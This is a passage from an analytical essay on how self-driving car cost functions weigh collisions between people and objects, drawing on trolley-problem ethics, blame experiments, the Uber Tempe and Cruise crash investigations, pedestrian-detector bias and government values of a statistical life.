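A designer who thinks killing is worse than letting die could add a penalty like this to the cost function. But that would be a way of ranking outcomes, so it could not justify refusing to rank them. It would also give no reason to avoid hitting the bin. Thomson objected to making another person bear the harm, so even on her later view, the bystander may send the trolley down a track that has only a bin on it.

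A designer also has more freedom to refuse a trade between people than one between a bin and a person. Thomson reported in 1985 that everyone she asked thought the tram driver may turn towards one man to save five, but only some thought he must. A designer who declines to make that trade can therefore point to disagreement about whether it is required. It is hard to imagine similar disagreement about whether a car must hit a bin to spare a person.

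### Reflex and premeditation

Patrick Lin contrasts a driver's reflex with a designer's premeditation. A driver who swerves into a cyclist in a moment of panic has done something terrible, but hardly on purpose, whereas a programmer who writes the same swerve into the software seems to have planned it.

Davnall notes that the law makes some allowance for a driver's lack of time. Designers who left the weights equal can't claim that allowance any more than those who wrote a ranking, because they can think the decision through just as carefully beforehand.

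Even if leaving the ranking unmade is a choice, it isn't necessarily as bad as making one. Nyholm reports an objection by the philosopher John Harris, who finds it highly problematic for cars to "target" some people rather than others, since that seems to involve judging who should live. Planning such targeting in advance makes it worse. People who learn that a company has planned to hit cyclists before drivers have good reason to resent it, even if the plan slightly reduces total deaths. Nobody has the same complaint about a plan to hit bins before people.

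Programmers may be justified in leaving an instruction out even when they foresee that harm will follow. Nyholm recalls a case that Kamm invented in 1996, in which the programmers of a self-driving ambulance must decide beforehand whether it will always put speed first, even if it hits pedestrians on the way to hospital. If they leave out the instruction to put speed first, some patients will arrive too late. Although the programmers know this and could prevent it, most people would probably still want them to leave the instruction out. They are justified by the harm it would do to pedestrians, which they have to compare with the harm to patients.

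Davnall thinks it is at least plausible that releasing driverless cars without exhaustive debate on these questions is irresponsible, because the engineers' decisions will apply to every car of that design. Requiring such debate for every possible dilemma is too demanding, because lives could be lost during a long delay, as Templeton warned. Whether a car should hit a pedestrian or a bin needs much less debate, so a company could settle that question quickly and spend the rest of its time on whether the software can tell them apart.

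### Refusing on principle

Some people would refuse to rank potential victims even with perfect sensors and unlimited time, because they think a machine should treat everyone equally. A car built on that principle would still need a rule for steering.

*Impartiality Preferences in Sacrificial Moral Dilemmas Involving Autonomous Vehicles* (Paulo, Kirchmair and Bigman, 2025) uses the philosopher Bernard Gert's definition of impartiality, under which a choice is impartial when a certain kind of consideration has no influence on it. An instruction to ignore age and gender therefore excludes some reasons for a decision without settling what the car should do. The designer still has to add a rule, such as staying on course, choosing at random, alternating between victims or saving the larger group.

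All of these rules are impartial, but they lead to different deaths. Suppose a woman is in front of the car and a man is to one side. If the car always stays on course, it kills the woman every time. The rule doesn't depend on her gender, but she and the man don't have equal chances of surviving. Sometimes a single rule isn't enough. In another example from Paulo and colleagues, a car will kill a mother and her child unless it swerves one way, killing only the child, or the other way, killing only the mother. Staying on course is impartial but kills both. A rule to save as many lives as possible requires the car to swerve but doesn't determine the direction. Paulo and colleagues suggest combining the two ideas by ruling out the course that kills both, then choosing at random between the others.

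They also asked 102 people which rule they preferred. In every scenario the car's brakes had failed, and participants could sacrifice one person, sacrifice the other, or choose a third, impartial option that ignored personal traits. Participants took the third option 76% of the time when it was inaction, 67% when it was a random choice, and 61% when it was alternating. Their choices also depended on who was at risk. They took the impartial option in 90% of choices between a man and a woman and 74% of choices between a doctor and a homeless person, but only 41% of choices between a child and an elderly person. The sample was small, but the results suggest that many people who like impartiality drop it once they think a difference matters.

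The philosopher John Taurek made the best-known case for random choice in "Should the Numbers Count?" (1977). He imagined having a drug that could save either one person who needs all of it or five people who need a fifth each. Taurek would toss a coin, which gives each of the six an even chance of surviving. He argued that none of the five stands to lose more than the one does, and that no single person suffers all five deaths. Most philosophers think the coin toss lets too many people die, since it leads to three deaths on average and giving the drug to the five leads to one.

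Taurek's view is easier to accept when there is one person on each side, because giving each side an equal chance no longer risks losing the larger group. In a car, though, a coin toss can still increase the expected harm. If the bin on the shoulder in the running example were a second pedestrian, a car that always brakes in its lane would hit the pedestrian there at 25 km/h. If the car tossed a coin, half of the collisions would happen on the shoulder at 35 km/h. The average squared speed would rise from 625 to 925, which the example's formula counts as about 50% more harm. Davnall gives another reason to avoid the coin: people can most easily predict and react to a car that brakes in a straight line. Taurek was also writing about whom to rescue, and a company whose own car is the danger may have a stronger duty to reduce the harm, even if the result is less fair.

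Choosing not to know people's personal traits is the most widely shared of these refusals, and some legal codes already require it. Davnall argues that weighing criminals against law-abiding citizens would make the right to life depend on other values. A car also couldn't wait for an emergency before looking up somebody's record, so every car would have to collect information about everyone near it all the time. Richer pedestrians would probably find ways to tamper with the information cars received. These objections don't apply to detecting that someone is a person, which requires no database and exposes nobody's private life.

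Chris Gerdes defends another kind of refusal in his interview with Stanford HAI. He thinks a driverless car owes a duty of care to everybody on the road. If a cyclist swings in front of it, the car should do everything physically possible to avoid him "without dragging anybody else into it." It shouldn't compare his likely injuries with those of people in the next lane, who were obeying the rules and had no part in the problem. This explains why staying in the lane can seem fair even though the car does more than let the cyclist die. It works less well when nobody is to blame for the emergency, as when a small child runs into the road, though Gerdes could still say that people on the pavement are less involved than the child.

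His principle supports distinguishing people from bins. If the only thing beside the lane is a bin, swerving into it involves nobody else, so to follow the principle the car has to detect whether the object on the shoulder is a person. The other principles require the same distinction, because equal chances are owed to people, and ignoring age or gender is a way of respecting them. Taurek was happy to add up the value of objects when deciding what to save from a fire, but he objected to treating people in the same way. His argument for equal chances therefore doesn't apply to a choice between a pedestrian and a bin.

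### How people judge a machine that does not act

Experiments can't settle what designers ought to do, but they can test whether people really see inaction by a machine as neutral.

Meder, Fleischhut and colleagues (2019), in *How Should Autonomous Cars Drive?*, ran two studies with a total of 1,638 participants. *To crash or swerve?* describes the first, which asked 872 people about a pedestrian who suddenly appears in front of a driverless car. The car could brake in its lane, or brake and swerve towards the pavement, where it might hit a bystander. The chance of hitting the pedestrian was 20%, 50% or 80%. Some participants were told that the chance of hitting the bystander was 50%, and others were told that the car couldn't estimate it.

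When the pedestrian's risk was 20% and the bystander's was 50%, nobody wanted the car to swerve. When both were 50%, the expected number of collisions was the same either way, but participants still found staying in the lane more acceptable. About 70% wanted the car to stay when the bystander's risk was unknown. Meder and colleagues conclude that people see braking in the lane as a reasonable default, even where it doesn't minimise the expected loss. But when participants knew the probabilities, their answers varied considerably with them.

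The second experiment asked 766 people to judge the car after the event. If it had stayed in its lane, their view of what it should have done didn't depend on whether it had hit anyone. If it had swerved, about 40% favoured swerving when nobody was hurt, but fewer than 20% did when it had hit somebody. This gives a manufacturer a mostly non-ethical reason to prefer braking, because a swerve that hits someone will look much worse in hindsight. Both experiments put a person on each path, so they don't support braking into a pedestrian to avoid hitting a bin.

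Other research seems to point the opposite way. *Sacrifice One For the Good of Many?* (Malle, Scheutz and colleagues, 2015) compared how people judged humans and robots in two online experiments with 316 participants. In a trolley problem set in a mine, a repairman or a repair robot could divert a train, killing one miner and saving four. According to the summary in *Moral Judgments of Human vs. AI Agents in Moral Dilemmas*, participants blamed the human considerably more for diverting the train than for leaving it alone, but blamed the robot almost as much for leaving it alone as for diverting it.

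An early Japanese study didn't find this pattern, but its methods differed from Malle's. Komatsu, Malle and Scheutz (2021), in *Blaming the Reluctant Robot*, therefore ran closer comparisons. In one of their experiments, the repairman or robot could save four miners by opening a chute, which would drop another miner to his death. The researchers analysed answers from 712 people in Japan and 422 in the United States, who marked their blame on a slider. These are the averages for the two countries together:

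| | Opens the chute | Leaves it closed |
|---|---|---|
| Human | 41.2 | 14.3 |
| Robot | 42.4 | 23.7 |

People blamed the robot more than the human for leaving the chute closed, but blamed the two about equally for opening it. The gap in blame for leaving it closed was larger in Japan than in the American sample, where it wasn't statistically significant. Among participants who had said beforehand that opening the chute was permissible, the gap was almost 17 points in both countries. Komatsu and colleagues also cite a series of studies with more than 3,000 Americans, who again judged robots more harshly than humans only for failing to act.

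This is good evidence that people give machines less credit for not acting. It doesn't show that they consider inaction as bad as action, since even the robot in the table gets much less blame for leaving the chute closed than for opening it. The results also fit better with Meder's than they first appear to. In the mine, three more people are certain to die if nothing is done. In Meder's experiments, there was one person on each path, and nobody knew whether the car would hit either of them. People can favour a default in the second situation and still expect a machine to abandon it when enough lives are at stake.

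People care about more than how many are saved. *Innocence over utilitarianism* reports eight experiments, with 3,752 participants, in which an agent had to rescue somebody rather than do nothing. Participants judged a robot more favourably for rescuing one innocent victim of an accident than for rescuing two people who were to blame for it. They seem to share some of Gerdes' concern with who caused the problem.

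The robot in the mine is also a bystander, since the danger comes from a train it isn't driving. A driverless car is itself the danger, so people might be less forgiving when it holds its course, but these experiments didn't test that. They also didn't measure how much people blame designers. Komatsu and colleagues excluded from their blame comparison everyone who refused to judge the robot, which was 19% of the participants in Japan who read about a robot and 25% of those in the United States. Some of these people had objected that it was only a robot, and others had blamed its designers.

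## Choosing the categories and acting when the car is unsure what it sees

A design team that refuses to rank people against each other still needs a car that can tell a person from a bin. The team also has to decide which other differences between things on the street should affect how the car weighs a collision, and what the car should do when its sensors can't identify what is ahead.

### Which differences to count

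A category belongs in the cost function only if the car can detect it in time and if it changes how much harm a collision would do. Some traits meet both conditions and would still be wrong to use. Gerdes and Thornton repeat an example from the researcher Noah Goodall, in which a car hits a motorcyclist wearing a helmet instead of one without, because the helmet improves the rider's chance of survival. This makes riders who wear helmets more likely to be hit and so discourages people from wearing them, even though it may minimise the harm in a single crash. Steering towards vehicles with better crash protection would likewise punish people for buying them.

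Gerdes and Thornton propose only three categories. The car should give first priority to avoiding pedestrians and cyclists, then other vehicles, then any other object. It does not estimate injuries, partly because its sensors may not detect a person's posture or which way they are facing. Gerdes and Thornton accept that this will sometimes give a poor result, such as serious damage to property to spare a pedestrian a minor injury.

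Categories this coarse hide many differences. "Any other object" includes an empty cardboard box, a dog and a concrete post, though only the post is likely to injure the passengers. "Other vehicles" includes an empty parked van and presumably a motorcyclist, who has no more bodywork around him than a cyclist.

A longer list of categories isn't necessarily safer. *Misdetection Risk-aware Adaptive LiDAR Sensing for Automotive Driving* (Hogendoorn, Wosten and colleagues, 2025) gives separate cost factors to about a dozen kinds of object, so that a lidar can direct more laser power to places where missing something would be more serious. Pedestrians, bicycles and trucks get 1, cars about 0.91, barriers 0.567, and debris and traffic cones 0.556. If a planner used these sensor-aiming factors to choose between collisions, and treated a bin like a traffic cone, a pedestrian would count for only 1.8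 bins. The car in the running example swerves at a ratio of 1.96, so it would hit the pedestrian.

### Prams, wheelchairs, dogs and boxes

Many awkward cases are easier to handle if the software uses one set of categories for prediction and another for cost. Prediction benefits from fine distinctions, because a wheelchair user can't step sideways and a cyclist moves faster than someone on foot. The cost function can give all these people the same weight. If the perception module's classification switches between "cyclist" and "wheelchair user", the forecast may change, but the cost of hitting the person doesn't.

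With a single set of categories, a wheelchair user might be classed as a small vehicle, a category that fits the wheels but not the exposed person. A pram might be classed as a pushed object, like a shopping trolley, and its hood can hide the baby from every sensor. Some prams are empty, but the car can't tell which, so the designers have to choose what it assumes, and wrongly assuming that a pram is empty is by far the worse mistake.

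A person lying on the road is the strongest case for using two sets of categories, one for prediction and one for cost. "Static object" describes the person fairly well for prediction, but using the same label for cost would make hitting them count the same as hitting a bin. The car may also never label them correctly, because someone lying down lacks the upright outline and walking legs that help software recognise a pedestrian.

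Dogs need their own category in both sets. If the car treats a dog as a static object, it won't predict that the dog might run. If hitting a dog has the same weight as hitting a bin, the car won't accept even a slightly harder impact with a bin to spare the dog. If it has the same weight as hitting a person, the car will take the same risks to spare a dog as to spare a person. An intermediate weight avoids both results, but only if the car can distinguish a dog from a crawling toddler. When it can't, it should act mainly on the possibility that it has detected a toddler.

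The sensors can detect the surface of a cardboard box but not its contents. Most boxes on the road are probably light enough to hit safely, and a car that brakes hard for one may be struck from behind, so the coarse category can make the car too cautious.

A car can acceptably use some traits to decide when to be cautious, but not to decide whom to hit. If it slows down when it recognises a child, it delays its passengers by a few seconds. If it used the same information to hit an adult instead of the child, it would be ranking people in a way that many reject.

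### Acting on a one percent chance

In case 1 of the running example, the car can brake in its lane and hit what is ahead at 25 km/h, or swerve and hit a bin on the shoulder at 35 km/h. Suppose the thing ahead is a pedestrian with probability p and otherwise another bin. The planner can compare expected costs, which means multiplying the cost of each possibility by its probability and adding the results. If a pedestrian has weight P and a bin has weight 1, the expected costs are

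staying in lane: 625 × (pP + 1 − p)

swerving: 1,225

The car should swerve when

p > 0.96 / (P − 1)

That happens once p passes about 1% with a pedestrian weight of 100, or about 11% with a weight of 10. With a higher weight, the car needs less evidence before it acts as if a person might be there.

A simpler system picks the most likely label and passes it to the planner as if it were certain. The car then stays in its lane until the probability that the object is a pedestrian reaches 50%, even if its designers gave a pedestrian a weight of 100. In 100 scenes where that probability is 40%, it would hit about 40 pedestrians, whereas a car comparing expected costs would hit none.

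Rearranging the formula shows that a car that swerves only when p exceeds a threshold t will swerve in the same cases as a planner that compares expected costs with a pedestrian weight of 1 + 0.96/t.

| Chance of a pedestrian at which the car swerves | Implicit weight of a pedestrian |
|---|---|
| 1% | 97 |
| 10% | 10.6 |
| 25% | 4.8 |
| 50% | 2.9 |
| 75% | 2.3 |

These figures apply only to this scene because they depend on the two impact speeds. But a confidence threshold always sets costs, even if the engineers who choose it don't think of it that way. A company could settle on a weight of 100 for hitting a pedestrian after months of debate, then lose most of the effect because another team set the perception module to report a person only at 50% confidence or higher.

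A low threshold means many false alarms. If the chance that the object is a pedestrian is 2% and the weight on hitting a pedestrian is 100, the car swerves every time, and in 98 cases out of 100 it avoids one bin and hits another harder. By the designers' weights, sparing a pedestrian in the other two cases is worth those 98 harder collisions.

The object on the shoulder may be uncertain too. If it is a pedestrian with probability s, and the weight is still 100, the car should swerve only when

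p > 0.0097 + 1.96s

p has to exceed about 3% if s is 1%, and about 21% if s is 10%. Doubt about the shoulder counts for almost twice as much as doubt about the lane because an impact on the shoulder would be faster.

This weakens the excuse of Company A, the invented firm that gave people and bins equal weights because its software confused them. A planner using accurate probabilities would swerve only when the evidence favoured swerving. Measured by its own weights, it would do at least as well on average as a planner that ignored categories. The excuse still holds if the probabilities are inaccurate. Accurate here means that, of all the objects given a 2% chance of being a person, about 2 in 100 are people. A detector's confidence score often fails this test, and with a threshold near 1%, a small error in the score can change where the car goes.

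### The changing labels in Tempe

On 18 March 2018, in Tempe, Arizona, a test car from Uber's self-driving division killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road at night. The software first detected her 5.6 seconds before impact. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport accidents, reconstructed how the software labelled her and the path it predicted for her.

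| Seconds before impact | Label | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Other | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Travelling along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternates between vehicle and other | Alternates between stationary and travelling along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Travelling along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's path |
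| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's path |

Whenever the label changed, the software stopped using the positions it had recorded and treated her as a new object, so it did not take her steady movement across the road into account. If a label lasted long enough, the software combined the new positions with a typical goal for that category. For a vehicle or bicycle in a lane, that goal was to continue along the lane. An object labelled "other" had no goal, and the software disregarded it unless it was directly in the car's path.

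The right label might not have been enough. The software had a category for pedestrians, but it didn't assign the goal of crossing the road to pedestrians away from a crosswalk. It could still predict a crossing from a pedestrian's speed, as long as the label stayed the same. Uber could easily have foreseen that the software needed to do more. Its test fleet had driven the route about 50,000 times, its operators had encountered people crossing away from crosswalks, and it trained them to expect this.

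The software recognised an emergency 1.2 seconds before impact. By then, avoiding the woman would have required braking harder than the software's limit of 7 metres per second squared. Uber had programmed a one-second pause for such situations because it worried that false alarms would make the car brake or swerve violently. During the pause, the software would not brake while it checked the hazard or the human operator took over. But it gave the operator no warning when the pause began, and she had been looking down towards her phone, which was streaming a television show.

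After the pause, the software braked hard only if this could prevent the collision entirely. Otherwise it sounded an alert and began to slow the car gradually. In cost-function terms, Uber's rule gave no value to a slower impact. The car hit the woman at 39 mph. By a rough calculation from the recorded speeds, braking at the limit from the moment the software recognised the emergency would have reduced that to below 20 mph, if the brakes had taken hold at once.

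If hitting a person is a thousand times as bad as braking hard for nothing, and braking would prevent the collision, a car should brake once the chance that a person is there reaches about one in a thousand. But cars pass so many harmless objects that a badly calibrated detector could cause false alarms many times a day, and the car behind might hit them each time they brake hard. The NTSB accepted that a pause might be technically reasonable in software still under development. It criticised Uber for combining the pause with a rule against braking only to make a crash less severe, and for switching off the Volvo's own emergency braking without fully replacing it.

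Uber later removed the pause and let the car brake hard to reduce the severity of a crash. It also made the software keep an object's past positions when its label changed and account for pedestrians who cross anywhere. The company reported no increase in false alarms, but its test cars were by then limited to 25 mph, down from 45. In Uber's own simulation of the crash, the new software braked more than four seconds before the original impact and avoided the woman.

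The changing labels were dangerous because they disrupted the car's forecast of the pedestrian's path. Nobody at Uber had decided that a pedestrian mattered less than a bicycle, and better collision weights wouldn't have helped. A tracker that just recorded something moving across the road at walking pace would have had a better chance of saving her, even if it never identified her as a person.

### When the software mislabels the collision

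A robotaxi can also misclassify what has just happened to it. On 2 October 2023, in San Francisco, a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a robotaxi from Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary. According to the timeline in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024), the robotaxi hit her at 18.6 mph, ran over her and stopped with her underneath.

Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023) explains that the software chose its next action based partly on where the car had been hit. It mistook the impact for a side collision and tried to pull over out of traffic. The car moved off about a twentieth of a second after stopping and dragged the woman about 20 feet, until the software stopped it because its wheels were slipping. A side camera had her feet and lower legs in view throughout, but the software detected her legs only briefly and did not classify or track them.

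The car could have stayed where it was. This would have blocked a lane, but that mattered little compared with the chance that somebody was underneath, and the car had been tracking a pedestrian only seconds earlier. Cruise estimated that a similar fault could cause a collision with a risk of serious injury once every 10 million to 100 million miles. It changed the software so that the car would have stayed still.

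### Whom the detectors miss

Published tests of pedestrian detection mostly use research software and individual camera images. Robotaxis combine several kinds of sensor and many successive images, so they probably miss far fewer people. But whatever hides somebody in one image is likely to hide them in the next, so successive images aren't independent chances to detect them.

*Beyond Overall Accuracy* (Khoshkdahan, Akbari and colleagues, 2025) tested eight detectors on street scenes containing about 195,000 pedestrians in 31 European cities. A detector gives each possible person a confidence score, and the researchers discarded detections that scored below a chosen threshold. YOLOv12-X, a general-purpose detector, missed 5.5% of pedestrians with no threshold and 51.3% with a threshold of 0.75. The best detector, Cascade R-CNN, went from 1.2% to 10.8%. Lower thresholds find more people but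 also let through more random guesses, so the setting with the lowest miss rate isn't necessarily the best.

At a threshold of 0.25, the detectors on average missed people seen from the side 3 percentage points more often than people facing the camera, and 6.3 points more often than people facing away. This matters because someone crossing in front of a car is usually side-on to it. People standing with their legs together were also harder to detect than people in a walking pose. Hiding part of the lower body raised the miss rate by about 21 points, compared with about 5 points for part of the head. A parked car can hide someone's legs, and presumably a pram can too.

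Pedestrian detectors miss children much more often than they miss adults. *Age and gender bias in pedestrian detection algorithms* (2019) found this in an early audit, and *Bias Behind the Wheel* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2023) found it again in eight later detectors. On average, those eight missed 43.9% of children and 23.8% of adults. At night, they missed 63.2% and 37.7%. The test included only 591 children, but all eight detectors missed a larger share of children than of adults. Children's smaller size in the image probably explains much of the difference.

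A company could therefore leave age out of its cost function and still protect children less. Faster R-CNN, one of the more accurate detectors in the test, missed 26.1% of children and 5.2% of adults. A planner can't weigh a child as a person if the perception module never detects the child. To treat children and adults equally, engineers have to measure detection rates by age, even if the car never uses age to choose between people.

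The evidence on skin tone is mixed. Li and colleagues found that detectors missed an average of 30.2% of people with lighter skin and 29.7% of people with darker skin, though three of the eight detectors missed lighter-skinned people significantly more often. But *Fairness in Autonomous Driving* (2024) describes an earlier study in which detectors did better on people with lighter skin. The result seems to depend on the detector and the images, so a company can't assume that its own system detects both groups equally well. Li and colleagues found only a small difference between men and women by day, but at night the detectors missed 36.6% of women and 33.2% of men.

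### Detecting an obstacle without naming it

A car doesn't always need to identify an object to avoid it, because lidar returns from a solid surface show that a space is occupied. In the last third of a second before the San Francisco collision, Cruise's software had largely lost track of the woman as a pedestrian, but it still detected "occupied space" ahead. Its designers had programmed it to presume that such a space might contain a vulnerable road user, so it steered and braked. Koopman lists this among the things that went right, although the command to steer and brake came only a quarter of a second before impact. If the car had braked as soon as she entered its lane, about half a second earlier, it would not have touched her.

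A car can also use an object's location in place of a label. Hogendoorn and colleagues divide the surroundings into small cells and assign each one the cost of hitting the most vulnerable road user expected there, so an area open to pedestrians gets a higher cost than one reserved for vehicles. This is a sensible way to treat an unidentified object near a crosswalk, but people also walk where they aren't allowed to. The method would have repeated Uber's mistake in Tempe, where signs told pedestrians not to cross.

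Other researchers have focused on uncertainty about how pedestrians will move. For *Enhancing Pedestrian Safety Through Automated Emergency Steering*, Tolksdorf, Muñoz Sánchez and colleagues (2026) built a test car that responds to pedestrians its sensors detect late, for example when they step out from behind an obstruction. When a collision threatens, the software generates several ways of braking or steering within the lane, estimates the risk of each across the pedestrian's possible future positions, and selects the one with the lowest risk. The car behaved more safely than it did with a comparison method that ignored uncertainty. The system must detect a pedestrian before it can forecast their movement, so it complements the presumption about occupied space.

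Treating every unidentified object as a person works well when the car only has to decide whether to slow down. It helps less when the car must hit one of two things. If the car can't identify either object in the running example, it gives both a weight of 100 and stays in its lane because the impact there is slower, as it would with no categories. If it recognises the bin on the shoulder, it swerves, even though it doesn't know what is ahead. To swerve safely, the car has to be confident that it has identified the bin correctly.

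## Putting numbers on different impacts

The running example gives a pedestrian a weight of 100 and a bin a weight of 1, but both numbers are invented. A company writing a real cost function can set its numbers by estimating how badly each collision would injure people, using the sums that governments rely on when they compare safety with money, copying the choices of human drivers, or letting its engineers pick figures that look reasonable.

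### Estimating the injury

Impact speed alone is a poor measure of harm, because a truck driver and a cyclist who collide at 30 km/h fare very differently. A better measure is how abruptly each one's own speed changes. In *An Ethical Trajectory Planning Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles*, Maximilian Geisslinger and his colleagues calculate that change for a road user A who collides with a road user B:

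Δv_A = m_B / (m_A + m_B) × √(v_A² + v_B² − 2·v_A·v_B·cos α)

Here m is mass, v is speed before the impact and α is the angle between the two directions of travel. The square root gives the speed at which the two come together. If a car doing 50 km/h hits one doing 30 km/h, this speed is 20 km/h from behind and 80 km/h head-on. The fraction in front gives each one's share of this speed as its change in speed, and the lighter one gets the larger share. If the car in the running example weighs 2,000 kg and the pedestrian 80 kg, the 25 km/h collision changes the pedestrian's speed by 24 km/h and the car's by 1 km/h.

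A second formula turns the change in speed into harm, on a scale from 0 to 1:

H = 1 / (1 + e^(c₀ − c₁·Δv_A − c_area))

The researchers treat H as the probability of an injury of at least level 3 on the Maximum Abbreviated Injury Scale (MAIS), which grades a person's worst injury from 1 (minor) to 6 (unsurvivable). They estimated the constants from a US government sample of crashes, and c_area depends on which part of the vehicle is hit. They fitted the formula separately for people inside vehicles and for unprotected people such as pedestrians and cyclists, so the same change in speed can mean more harm to a cyclist than to a driver. Their planner multiplies harm by the probability of a collision and uses the result to distribute risk among road users.

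Invented constants can show the shape of this logistic curve. With c₀ at 5, c₁ at 0.1 and c_area at 0, the pedestrian's chance of a serious injury or worse is 7% at 25 km/h, 16% at 35 km/h, 85% at 70 km/h and 99% at 100 km/h. The squared speed in the running example doubles between 70 and 100 km/h, although the pedestrian is very likely to be gravely hurt at either speed.

This method's advantages are that it rests on physics and crash records, a car can calculate it in an instant, and nobody has to set the value of a person relative to a bin. The researchers deliberately left out property damage, along with age, gender and other personal traits. In case 1 of the running example, hitting the bin therefore counts for almost nothing beyond a slight jolt to the passengers, so the car swerves.

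But counting only injuries to people can produce odd results. Hitting a dog would matter only for the risk that the impact injures the passengers. The planner would also wreck an empty parked car to spare somebody a one-in-a-million chance of a serious injury, as long as the manoeuvre endangered nobody else. A company that finds either result absurd has to add a term for animals or property and decide how to weigh it against injuries.

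The cut-off at level 3 implies another ranking. The researchers didn't want to judge whether death is worse than a lifelong disability, so they counted every injury from level 3 upwards as the same event. A collision with a 20% chance of killing someone therefore scores the same as one with a 20% chance of a serious injury from which the person recovers. Moderate injuries add nothing to the score themselves, though a collision likely to cause them usually has some chance of causing worse ones, which do count.

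Because the formula includes mass, the vehicles people choose can also affect which collision a planner selects. The two vehicles' changes in speed always add up to the speed at which they come together, so mass only determines how that total is split. If the 2,000 kg robotaxi hits a stationary 1,000 kg car at 50 km/h, the speed of the people in the small car changes by 33 km/h and that of the robotaxi's passengers by 17. If it hits a stationary 3,000 kg van instead, the change is 20 km/h for the people in the van and 30 for the robotaxi's passengers. A planner that counted only harm to other people would select the van, while one that counted only harm to its passengers would select the small car.

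Crash records have their own gaps. The US sample covers police-reported crashes, and people presumably report gentle bumps less often when nobody is hurt, which would make slow impacts look more dangerous than they are. Every moving car has a driver but many have no front passenger, so a model fitted to the raw data could also underestimate the harm from impacts on the passenger's side. The researchers corrected for this by treating the two sides symmetrically. They warn that any remaining bias in the harm model directly affects the car's ethical decisions.

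### What a government will pay to prevent a death

Governments have long needed a common measure for injuries and property damage, because they must decide which dangerous junctions are worth rebuilding. The US Department of Transportation uses the value of a statistical life. Its *Revised Departmental Guidance 2016* defines this as the extra cost that people would bear for safety improvements that together prevent one expected death. If 10,000 people would each pay $1,000 to remove a 1 in 10,000 risk of dying, they would pay $10 million in total to prevent one expected death, so the value is $10 million.

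USDOT based its figure on wages, since employers have to pay people more to take riskier jobs. It averaged nine studies, whose results ranged from about $7 million to $13 million in 2012 dollars, and excluded two results of $22 million and $36 million as implausibly high. It has since adjusted the average for prices and real incomes. The current value is $14.2 million for analyses with a base year of 2025, according to USDOT's *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021), a web page the department keeps up to date.

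Lesser injuries count as fractions of a death, which researchers derived from estimates of how much healthy life each kind of injury takes away. The department's truck and bus safety agency still uses the same fractions, as FMCSA's *Crash Cost Methodology* (2026) shows. Multiplying them by $14.2 million gives these values:

| Worst injury | Fraction of a death | Value |
|---|---|---|
| 1, minor | 0.003 | $43,000 |
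| 2, moderate | 0.047 | $667,000 |
| 3, serious | 0.105 | $1.49 million |
| 4, severe | 0.266 | $3.78 million |
| 5, critical | 0.593 | $8.42 million |
| 6, unsurvivable | 1 | $14.2 million |

These fractions could correct a flaw in the harm formula, whose cut-off makes a serious injury and a death count equally. USDOT counts the death as almost ten times as bad. A planner could estimate the probability of each injury level separately, multiply each probability by its fraction and add up the results.

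The dollar values also allow a comparison between a person and a car. Suppose a robotaxi can brake in its lane, with some probability p of badly injuring a pedestrian, or steer into an empty parked car and certainly damage it. For organisations applying for transport grants, USDOT (2024) recommended $1,254,700 for an injury that police at the scene would record as incapacitating, and $9,500 for a crash that damages only property, both in 2023 dollars. The planner should hit the parked car when

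p × 1,254,700 > 9,500

which means when p is above 0.76%, or about 1 in 130. If the pedestrian would die, with a value of $13.2 million, the threshold is about 1 in 1,400.

If p is 0.5%, braking has an expected cost of about $6,300, so a planner using these values would instead brake and avoid the parked car. Over 1,000 such encounters, the fleet would avoid $9.5 million of damage and incapacitate five people. By the department's values, society gains overall, but the savings go to the robotaxi company and the owners of parked cars, while the injuries fall on five pedestrians.

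Dividing these figures by $9,500 gives a pedestrian a weight of about 4 for a minor injury, 132 for an incapacitating one and 1,389 for a death. A bin costs less than a parked car, so the weights against a bin should be higher. In case 1 of the running example, the car swerves at any ratio above 1.96, so it swerves with all three weights. The choice of weight matters when the car isn't sure that the thing ahead is a person. Under the rule in the previous section, it would swerve once the probability of a person reached 30% with the lowest weight, 0.7% with the middle one and 0.07% with the highest. So even with money values, the car needs an injury model to determine which weight to use.

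The ratio between the costs of a fatal crash and a minor one also depends on what is counted in the cost of the minor crash. Under USDOT's grant values, a fatal crash is about 1,560 times as costly as one that damages only property. FMCSA's figures for large trucks are $15.2 million and $49,400, a ratio of 308. The two sets of figures don't contradict each other, because FMCSA includes traffic delays and bases its property damage estimate on a study of truck and bus crashes. But a company that switched from one ratio to the other would change the relative weights of the two crashes about fivefold without changing the value it places on a life.

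### Objections to pricing lives

Many people find it offensive to put a price on a life. USDOT replies that the figure values small reductions in risk, and that the phrase "value of a statistical life" has often caused misunderstanding. That is a fair answer for decisions such as how much room to leave a cyclist, which change many people's risks by a tiny amount. It works less well for the last second before a crash, when one pedestrian may face a 50% risk. USDOT warns that a constant value isn't appropriate for much larger risks. At a constant rate, somebody who would pay $1,000 to remove a 1 in 10,000 risk would have to pay $5 million to remove a 50% risk, which is more than almost anyone has.

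A company could answer that it sets the weight years earlier, when everyone's chance of being that pedestrian is still minute. This seems right but incomplete, and it is probably the best defence of using the figure in a car. The workers in the wage studies received extra pay for the risks they took, while pedestrians are neither paid for their risk nor asked whether they accept it.

What people would pay also depends on their income. USDOT assumes that the value rises in proportion to real income over time. If a company used the same adjustment to compare countries, it would program its cars to put pedestrians in twice as much danger for the same saving in a country with half the income. Within the United States, the department prevents this by using one value for everybody, whatever their age or income. That rule is a policy choice, and agencies have disagreed about it. According to PolicyRisk's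 *Kids' Lives No Longer Double-Worth*, the US Consumer Product Safety Commission had adopted a doubled value for children's lives and returned to a single value for all ages in February 2026.

An impact left unpriced can end up counted as zero. In 2025 USDOT stopped recommending a dollar value for carbon dioxide, according to its *Preparing a Benefit-Cost Analysis* (2026). A 2026 table from Caltrans, California's transport department, now lists the federal value as $0 beside California's $48. The economists who review an application for a road project also consider benefits that nobody has priced, so the zero need not decide the outcome. Nobody does this for a driverless car's planning software as it compares trajectories ten times a second.

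### Copying drivers' choices

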